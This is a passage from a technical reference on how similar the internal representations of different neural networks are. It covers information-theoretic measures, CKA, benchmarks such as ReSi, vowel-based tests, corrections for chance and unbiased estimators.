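|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation for S = 1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| CCE for S = 1, in nats | 0.000 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 0.191 |
| Correlation for S = 5 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CCE for S = 5, in nats | 0.004 | 0 | 0.102 | 0.246 | 0.734 |

Cleaner data always make the networks more similar, but more data can make them less similar. As n grows, the correlation first rises, then falls to zero at n = d, then rises towards 1. Simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden neurons supported the theory.

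In such a network, the output and the hidden neurons are all proportional to the same weighted sum, so ρ is also the correlation between the two networks' predictions. The theorem therefore applies to agreement in outputs as much as to agreement in internal representations. Two nonlinear networks can agree in one without agreeing in the other.

Umar and Laio checked nonlinear networks numerically. With 20 ReLU neurons on the same task, CCE again rose with S and was lowest near the interpolation threshold, where the number of examples now roughly equalled the number of first-layer weights, but it did not drop to zero there. They also trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with up to 25,000 images each, and used wrong labels as the noise. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and similar on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 networks in each pair started from the same weights,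 so this test shows the effect of different data but not of different starting weights.

### Better performance with a less informative layer

Umar and Laio conclude that closer alignment between networks does not imply better performance. Part of their evidence is that, for α > 1, linear networks have the same test error at every signal-to-noise ratio S, although their alignment differs. Whether the errors are the same depends on how one measures them. With a noise variance of 1 and α = 2, the mean squared error is 2 for both S = 1 and S = 5. But the targets have a variance of 2 when S = 1 and 6 when S = 5, so the first network does no better than always predicting the average, while the second explains two thirds of the variance. As a share of the targets' variance, the error falls whenever S rises, both for α below 1 and above it, so by this measure performance and alignment improve together.

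One comparison used a linear network and a ReLU network trained on the same data, each with 20 hidden neurons, and S was 5. The linear network had the lower test error at every sample size except around n = d, where its error diverges. Yet CCE was higher from the ReLU layer to the linear layer than in the other direction, so by this measure the ReLU network had the more informative representation, even though it did worse on the task.

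Umar and Laio attribute this to the greater expressivity of nonlinear networks, but a simpler reason may be enough. The task requires a single weighted sum, and the linear network's hidden layer keeps little else, while the ReLU layer can spread the inputs over up to 20 dimensions. Similarly, in the five-input example, two neurons predict one better than one predicts two. "More informative" here means that a layer better predicts which inputs are neighbours in the other layer, and some of that information may be useless for the task. Still, a symmetric measure such as CKA would give one number for the pair and could not show which layer contained more information.

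### Four vision models compared layer by layer

Two models can reach similar representations through different steps. For example, one might sort images by shape and then by colour, and another might do the reverse. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026) looked for such differences by computing information imbalance, with one nearest neighbour, between the layers of four large image models.

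| Model | Parameters | Design | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 1.36 billion | Transformer | Predicting the next pixel |
| DINOv2 | 1.14 billion | Transformer | Learning from images without labels, partly by imitating another network |
| ConvNeXt | 350 million | Convolutional | Classifying images |
| ViT | 304 million | Transformer | Classifying images |

They used 10,000 images from ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The variation between repeated samples stopped shrinking at about that number.

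In most pairs of models, layers at similar relative depths predicted each other best. Mahaut and Baroni also found that in the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a simple visual property with it, such as warm colours or a rough texture, compared with about 15% for random neighbours. Later layers increasingly grouped images by subject. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the early neighbours mostly had green backgrounds, while the late neighbours in three of the models were dogs, often of the same breed.

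iGPT was the exception. Its layers were all very similar, with an information imbalance of at most 0.15 between them, and they most resembled the early layers of the other models. Its neighbourhoods matched human descriptions of the images best in the middle layers and less well towards the end. This fits iGPT's task of predicting pixels, for which colour and texture remain useful up to the last layer. The layers could also be similar because a few highly variable neurons pass almost unchanged through the network. Distances give most weight to the neurons that vary most, so these few would preserve many neighbours.

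DINOv2 kept both kinds of information to the end, while the two classifiers lost much of the simple visual information in their later layers. This may explain why other models' layers predicted DINOv2's last layers poorly. Information imbalance reached 0.92 from an early iGPT layer to one of DINOv2's last layers, but was at most about 0.6 from a late DINOv2 layer to any iGPT layer. DINOv2 also has the widest hidden layers of the four models, which gives it more room to keep information.

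ConvNeXt's representations changed irregularly from layer to layer. Its middle layer predicted one layer with an information imbalance of about 0.2, the next with 0.3 and the one after with less than 0.2. Using more images did not smooth out these jumps. Linear classifiers trained on each layer showed similar jumps. In an extreme case, their accuracy at recognising one class reached 100% in an early layer, fell to 50% for several layers and then repeatedly jumped back up.

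Mahaut and Baroni suggest that convolution causes these jumps, because each neuron combines only nearby parts of the image. But two other ConvNeXt networks, trained by different methods, changed more smoothly, though less smoothly than most of the Transformers. The training method or the amount of data must therefore account for some of the irregularity. The four main models differ in size, training and often design, so comparing them cannot separate these causes. Separating them would require networks that differ in only one respect, with several copies of each trained from different starting weights.

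## How the measures compare when tested side by side

The measures described so far compute a score from activations differently, and each misses different things. The table lists their main properties, with CKA for comparison. "Best against itself" means that no other layer can score higher against a layer than the layer itself does.

| Measure | What is random | Coarse-graining | Changes that leave the score the same | Best against itself | Symmetric | Choices left to the user |
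|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information ratio of two layers | The input | Bins or a tolerance | Any bijection if exact; with a tolerance, only reordering is certain to | Yes | Yes | Bins or tolerance |
| Normalised mutual information of noisy encoders | The input and the encoder's noise | The encoder's own noise | Any bijection | No, estimates can exceed 1 | Yes | Denominator, method of estimation |
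| Neurons matched by mutual information | The input | Bins | Reordering, and a bijection of each neuron if exact | Yes | Only with one-to-one matching | Bins, matching rule |
| Gaussian mutual information | The input, with Gaussian activations | None | Invertible linear maps | Yes, infinite | Yes | None in the formula |
| Matrix-based Rényi mutual information | Nothing, as eigenvalues replace probabilities | Kernel bandwidth | Reordering, rotation, shifts | No | Yes | Kernel, bandwidth, order |
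| Distance between readout predictions | The readout's weights and noise | The noise | Rotation, uniform scaling | Yes | Yes | Amount of noise |
| Reconstruction score from usable information | The input | Limits of the predictive family | Depends on the family | Yes | Yes, by taking the lower direction | Predictive family |
| Information imbalance | The pair of inputs | Ranks in place of distances | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling | Yes | No | Distance, number of neighbours |
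| CKA, inner products | The input | None | Rotation, shifts, uniform scaling | Yes | Yes | Kernel |

All nine measures compare responses to the same inputs, and their scores depend on which inputs the experimenter uses but not on the order of the neurons. The exact information ratio doesn't change under any bijection, and Gaussian mutual information doesn't change under any invertible linear map. Both saturate easily on wide layers. Most of the others avoid or delay saturation by accounting for geometry, noise or the limits of a predictor, which usually requires the experimenter to choose a setting.

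Researchers disagree about which differences between networks a measure should ignore, so these properties do not determine which measure to use. Researchers can instead test the measures on trained networks and see which give sensible results.

### Tests without a known right answer

Nobody knows how similar two trained networks are, so a test of similarity measures needs a substitute for the right answer. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of substitute and combines them in one benchmark. The first uses the networks' behaviour. If two networks make different predictions, their representations should differ too. For the second, an experimenter trains groups of networks in different ways and expects networks from the same group to be more alike than networks from different groups. The layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues is of this second kind.

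The ReSi benchmark has six tests. The first two rely on behaviour and the rest on design:

- **Accuracy.** Similarity should fall as the difference between two networks' accuracies grows.
- **Outputs.** Similarity should fall as their predictions on individual inputs diverge.
- **Random labels.** The measure should separate networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on partly or fully random ones.
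- **Shortcuts.** It should separate networks by how reliably an artificial feature in their training data gave away the label.
- **Augmentation.** It should separate networks by how heavily the training data were altered to make them robust.
- **Layer order.** Within one network, layers further apart should be less similar.

For the first two tests, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, which gives 45 pairs. They calculated the rank correlation between the pairs' dissimilarity and their difference in behaviour. For the three tests with groups of networks, they trained five networks per group and measured how well high similarity picks out pairs from the same group. A perfect measure scores 1 on these tests. Guessing scores about 0.44 with two groups, where 20 of the 45 pairs come from the same group, and about 0.17 with five groups.

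An information measure can get a perfect result on one of the layer-order test's two scores without telling layers apart. That score counts how often a more distant pair of layers is no more similar than a closer pair between them. A saturated measure, which gives every pair a score of 1, always meets this condition. The exact information ratio also always meets it in a plain feedforward network, because the ratio of two layers is the later layer's entropy divided by the earlier one's, and entropy cannot rise with depth. In the tests with groups, a saturated measure does no better than guessing.

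### What the ReSi benchmark found

The benchmark covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven data sets of graphs, text and images. It compares only final hidden layers, except in the layer-order test. The table gives the results of six measures for BERT networks trained to recognise positive film reviews. Jaccard similarity compares an input's nearest neighbours in two layers. Concentricity describes how the activations lie around their average.

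| Measure | Accuracy | Outputs | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Procrustes | −0.14 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| CKA | −0.06 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| RSA | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Difference in concentricity | 0.12 | −0.02 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

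PWCCA orders the layers of BERT perfectly but fails most of the other tests. The difference in concentricity, which reduces each layer to a simple statistic, is excellent at detecting random labels but poor at detecting shortcuts. None of the 24 measures came first outright in more than one of the six tests for these networks.

Results also varied with the type of data. Across all tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity did best on images, although researchers have rarely used it for this purpose. Measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. Measures based on canonical correlations did worse overall than those based on similarity matrices, alignment or neighbours.

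A small change in how the data are prepared can matter more than the choice of formula. Two of the 24 measures are versions of Procrustes distance that differ only in whether they first scale each layer's table to the same overall size. On the random-label test for BERT, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the one without scored 0.86. For one of the graph networks, the scaled version had a correlation of 0.63 with differences in outputs, while the unscaled version had a correlation of −0.18.

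Some of the rankings probably reflect chance. The benchmark marks correlations of about 0.3 as significant at the 5% level. That threshold assumes the 45 pairs are independent, which they are not, because each of the ten networks appears in nine of them.

None of the 24 measures estimates entropy or mutual information, but the benchmark includes close relatives of several information measures: two scores built from canonical correlations, linear regression from one layer to another, a version of Li and colleagues' neuron matching that uses correlation instead of mutual information, and three measures based on neighbours. The neighbour measures did well, and information imbalance might too, but nobody has run it or any of the entropy-based scores through these tests.

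### Telling families of models apart

Another test by design checks whether a measure can tell families of existing models apart. In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 image models from six families, which differed in architecture and in whether training used labels. Their main statistic, d′, is the average similarity within families minus the average between families, divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the averages are 0.8 and 0.5 and both spreads are 0.1, d′ is 3. They also calculated the chance that a random pair of models from the same family scores higher than a random pair from different families.

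| Measure | What it allows when aligning layers | d′ | Chance of ranking a same-family pair higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | No alignment, compares distances | 3.95 | 93% |
| Soft matching | Pairing up neurons | 3.59 | 90% |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 3.03 | 90% |
| Linear regression | Any linear map | 2.02 | 81% |

Among the three measures that align layers, the stricter ones separated families better. Wu and colleagues suggest that strict measures filter out incidental variation and keep what is characteristic of a family. If the pattern continued, exact mutual information would separate families worst, because it allows any bijection and is therefore the least strict.

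The order was reversed, however, in ReSi's augmentation test on the image network ResNet-18, where linear regression scored 0.94, Procrustes with rotations 0.71 and Procrustes with reordering 0.41. The ReSi results therefore do not support a general rule. Strict measures seem to be better at recognising an architecture, while looser ones can be better at recognising what training did to networks with the same architecture.

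Family labels are also a questionable standard. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may have converged on similar representations, in which case a good measure should not separate them. All the convolutional networks trained without labels used the same architecture, ResNet-50, so that family was more uniform than the others from the start.

### Equal outputs and different representations

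Tests based on behaviour assume that networks with similar outputs have similar representations. For the last hidden layer, this is true if the outputs are exactly equal. In Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, the starting point is a type of model that includes most classifiers and language models. The model turns an input x into a vector f(x) with M numbers, has another such vector g(y) for each label y, and gives the labels probabilities

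p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

Suppose that a second model with vectors f′ and g′ gives exactly the same probabilities:

1. Choose a reference label y₀. The logarithm of p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) is f(x)·[g(y) − g(y₀)], and it must be the same in both models.
2. Choose M other labels and make the vectors g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a matrix L. Do the same with g′ to get L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input.
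3. If L is invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), so one representation is a linear map of the other. The map is invertible if the vectors f(x) vary in all M dimensions.

This result is a reason to prefer measures that are invariant to invertible linear maps, at least for the last hidden layer of models with more labels than dimensions. Two such models would get a perfect score under CCA but might not under CKA.

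The conclusion no longer holds when the outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the labels follow the other's. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the two models' representations are still far from being linear transformations of each other.

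For example, suppose two models classify pictures of cats, dogs, cars and trucks using two-dimensional representations. Each class has its own direction, either right, up, left or down. The vector f(x) has length 1 and points in the direction of the correct class. The label vectors point in the same four directions and have length ρ.

| Class | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
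| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

For a picture of a cat, both models give "cat" the highest probability, but the first gives "dog" a higher probability than "car" and the second does the reverse. As ρ grows, the probabilities of all the wrong labels shrink towards zero, and so does the difference between the models' outputs. Their KL divergence is 0.19 bits for ρ = 3, 0.02 bits for ρ = 6 and 0.0001 bits for ρ = 12. The representations do not change with ρ. If the four classes are equally common, the representations have a CKA of 0.5 and canonical correlations of 1 and 0. The information ratio is 1, because both models separate the same four classes.

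In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues with a less similar pair of representations, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 while the mean canonical correlation stayed at 0.001 or below. They also found something similar to this construction in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional representations. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but their mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. Their outputs were not close, however, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. The experiment therefore shows that equal performance does not imply similar representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. Networks with more than two dimensions also have more room to arrange ten classes consistently.

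### A distance between outputs that does constrain representations

KL divergence misses the disagreement over dogs and cars because it weights each label by its probability. Nielsen and colleagues define another distance that works with logarithms of probabilities and gives unlikely labels as much weight as likely ones. For each label y, its main term is

SDₓ[log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y)],

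where SDₓ is the standard deviation over inputs and ψ(y) is the standard deviation of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). Dividing by ψ removes differences in overall confidence, such as a larger ρ. The distance is the largest of these terms and of several related ones, some of which exchange the roles of inputs and labels. In the simulation, it stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished.

If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε. The dissimilarity measure runs from 0 to 1, so this bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.00065 for 768, the width of a layer in the standard version of BERT. The CIFAR-10 networks were about 1.55 apart, which gives a bound of 6.2, well above the maximum possible dissimilarity. In experiments with simple two-dimensional data, wider networks had outputs that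 were closer under this distance and representations that were more similar, even when the bound was uninformative.

The ReSi benchmark measures output difference in two ways. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which also gives little weight to unlikely labels, and the other only counts how often the top labels differ. A similarity measure would therefore score lower on this benchmark for correctly detecting a different arrangement of the classes.

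### The choice of inputs

All these tests fix the inputs and vary the measure. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) instead fixes the measure and varies the inputs, using vowels because the right answer is available from outside the networks. Phoneticians describe a vowel by two resonance frequencies of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing can extract from a recording. The distances between vowels plotted by these two frequencies give a reference for judging how a speech model arranges the same vowels.

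The study compared 27 representations in 15 languages, including trained speech models, simple spectral descriptions of the sound and networks with random weights. It averaged each model's activations over all occurrences of each vowel category, then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare the distances between categories with those on the map. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for spectral descriptions and 0.50 for untrained networks.

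RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the rankings. Without the untrained networks and other controls, the correlations were lower, from 0.78 to 0.91.

The choice of vowels had a much larger effect on the size of the result. The data set has 28 English vowel categories. If two researchers each pick five of them at random, their estimates of the gap between trained models and spectral descriptions differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the gap of 0.0545 that both are trying to measure. The number of categories made almost no difference to the average gap.

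Some of this variation comes from using so few categories. Five vowels have only ten distances between them, so any correlation based on those distances is unstable. With 14 categories, two random selections ranked the representations in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, but with five the correlation fell to 0.54. A small set is unavoidable for several languages, including Spanish and Polish, which have only about five vowels. The results on random selections come from English alone, because no other language in the sample has enough vowels.

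Other decisions favoured one kind of model. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 and those of the six strongest by only 0.03. Discarding vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds narrowed the gap in Polish from −0.047 to −0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski point out that no invariance can prevent such effects, because researchers make these decisions before applying the measure.

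Those numbers are for vowels and three geometric measures, but information measures also depend on which inputs are used. In the three-bit example at the start of this reference, leaving out half of the inputs raised the information ratio from 1/3 to 1/2. Entropy also depends on how often each input occurs, because changing those frequencies changes the probabilities even when the list of inputs stays the same.

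### Similarity that arises by chance

Two unrelated layers can have a high CKA if they are wide. If each has d neurons with independent Gaussian activations, measured on n inputs, CKA is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs this is 0.5, and with eight times as many neurons as inputs it is 0.89. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this affects a well-known claim, proposed in 2024, that networks become more alike as they grow, even if some learn from images and others from text. Larger networks are usually wider, so their CKA scores would rise even if they had nothing in common.

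A second problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score, which can be higher for deeper models simply because they have more pairs of layers. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while models with 24 and 32 layers have 768. If the scores varied independently around the same average with a normal distribution, the highest would lie about 2.6 standard deviations above the average for 144 pairs and 3.2 for 768.

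Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling:

1. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations for one input are paired with the other model's activations for a different input. Use the same shuffle for all of its layers.
2. Compute whatever the study reports, such as the highest score over all pairs of layers.
3. Repeat this many times (200 in their controlled experiments) and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the results exceed.
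4. Replace the original score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by zero if s is below τ.

For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. The adjusted mutual information of Vinh and colleagues works the same way but subtracts the average chance score instead of a threshold. Neither correction can fix an information ratio that has saturated at 1, because every shuffle also scores 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of a language model and an image model, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near 0.85 for a measure that counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. The chance level of this measure is only 10/1,023, or about 1%, and does not depend on width.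 They conclude that larger models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours, but find little evidence that they agree on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once, because the neighbour measure is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on it. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores the size of distances. For each model, the measure finds the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that two models share. After the same correction for chance, this overlap also rose with the models' ability. Agreement weakened at both the local and global scales when shared links also had to have similar lengths.

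This is evidence that the size of distances matters more than the difference between local and global, but the new measure is less global than it seems. The tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of it. Two models that agree only on nearest neighbours would therefore still share many links. The length requirement is also so strict that separately trained models could hardly be expected to meet it. At the setting that You and colleagues call moderate, a 1% difference in length reduces a shared link's weight to 0.37, and a 5% difference reduces it to less than 0.01.

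The results favour measures that use only the order of distances, such as information imbalance. But shuffling is a weak standard, because two untrained networks may also score above chance.

### Estimates without bias

Shuffling corrects a score after the event. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, instead look for a quantity that researchers can estimate from a sample without systematic error. They prove that this is impossible for CKA and for squared Procrustes distance. If k and h are the centred similarity functions of the two representations and ⟨k,h⟩ is the average of their product over pairs of inputs, then

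CKA = ⟨k,h⟩ / √(⟨k,k⟩ · ⟨h,h⟩),

CKD² = ⟨k,k⟩ + ⟨h,h⟩ − 2⟨k,h⟩.

Both formulas use the same three averages. Each average can be estimated without bias by leaving out the terms that compare an input or a neuron with itself. Sums of unbiased estimates are unbiased, so the squared centred kernel distance (CKD) also has an unbiased estimate. Dividing unbiased estimates or taking their square roots can introduce bias.

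If the inputs come from a finite list, the expected value of any estimate from a fixed number of samples is a polynomial in their probabilities. A quantity that is not such a polynomial therefore has no unbiased estimate. This rules out unbiased estimates of entropy and mutual information, because both contain logarithms.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the variance of their estimate. With M inputs and N₁ and N₂ sampled neurons, let

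ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂.

The variance is then at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε². With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each network, ε is 0.021. Using ten times as many inputs lowers ε only to 0.0201, while using ten times as many neurons lowers it to 0.003. The rate does not depend on how complex the inputs are, which helps experiments with natural images. Tests on random networks, trained image networks and recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques agreed with the theory. Balancing inputs and neurons matters most for brain recordings, since an experimenter can record every neuron in an artificial layer.

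A drawback of CKD is that it depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all activations in a layer multiplies its similarity function, k, by four, so the distance between the layer and its doubled copy is 3 times the size of k. That is farther than the distance to a completely unrelated layer whose similarity function is the same size as k, which is 1.41 times that size. Xiong and colleagues claim only that CKD's errors are easier to control, not that it is a better measure of similarity.

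### One score for a whole network

Taking the highest score over all pairs of layers is one way to compare whole networks, and averaging over all pairs, as in the five-bit experiment, is another. The first rewards depth, and the second can make a network more similar to another network than to itself. *From Layers to Networks* combines a network's layers into a single matrix before making any comparison:

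1. For each layer, centre the kernel matrix, scale it and add 1/N to every entry, so that no entry is negative and every row adds up to 1. Each row then gives the probabilities of stepping from one input to the others.
2. Multiply the matrices of the chosen layers. The product describes a random walk that takes one step in each layer.
3. Compute CKA, or a related score called distance correlation, between the products of the two networks.

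For a single layer, this gives ordinary CKA, because centring removes the added constant and scaling doesn't affect CKA. For several layers, there are no pairs to average, and a network compared with itself normally scores 1.

With distance correlation, 1 is also the highest possible score, so it doesn't have this flaw. CKA as the paper defines it can exceed 1, because the formula assumes a symmetric matrix and the product of several layers' matrices is generally not symmetric. Suppose that x is Gaussian, that one network's two layers output x and then x³, and that another's output x³ and then x. With inner products as the kernel, the CKA score between the two networks is 1.67. Normalising as distance correlation does would give 0.6.

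Multiplying layers also hides where a network discards information. The layers of the earlier example network keep five bits, three bits and one bit. If the kernel is 1 for identical activations and 0 otherwise, the product is proportional to the last layer's matrix, apart from the added constant. The network would then score 1 against another that keeps only that single bit in every layer. The method's theory assumes that layers differ from one another by independent noise. *From Layers to Networks* acknowledges that this is an idealisation, since each layer is computed from the one before.

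The method did well in several cases on the ReSi benchmark's behaviour tests. The table compares it with the best of the 24 original measures.

| Networks and test | Best original measure | Combined layers, CKA | Combined layers, distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, accuracy | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| BERT, outputs | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| SmolLM2, accuracy | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SmolLM2, outputs | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
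| ResNet-18, accuracy | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| VGG-11, accuracy | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The gain was clearest for the outputs of the language model SmolLM2. In a separate test of how BERT networks handle unfamiliar kinds of sentences, combining layers with CKA gave a rank correlation of 0.41 on one task, compared with 0.24 for the best of three other measures. Results on graphs were mixed.

Layers spread across the whole network worked best in the test of differences in accuracy, while the deepest layers worked best in the test of differences in outputs. Using every layer is not an option, because the product of many such matrices approaches one in which every row is the same, leaving nothing to compare. Part of the advantage over the original measures may therefore come from choosing the layers to suit each test.
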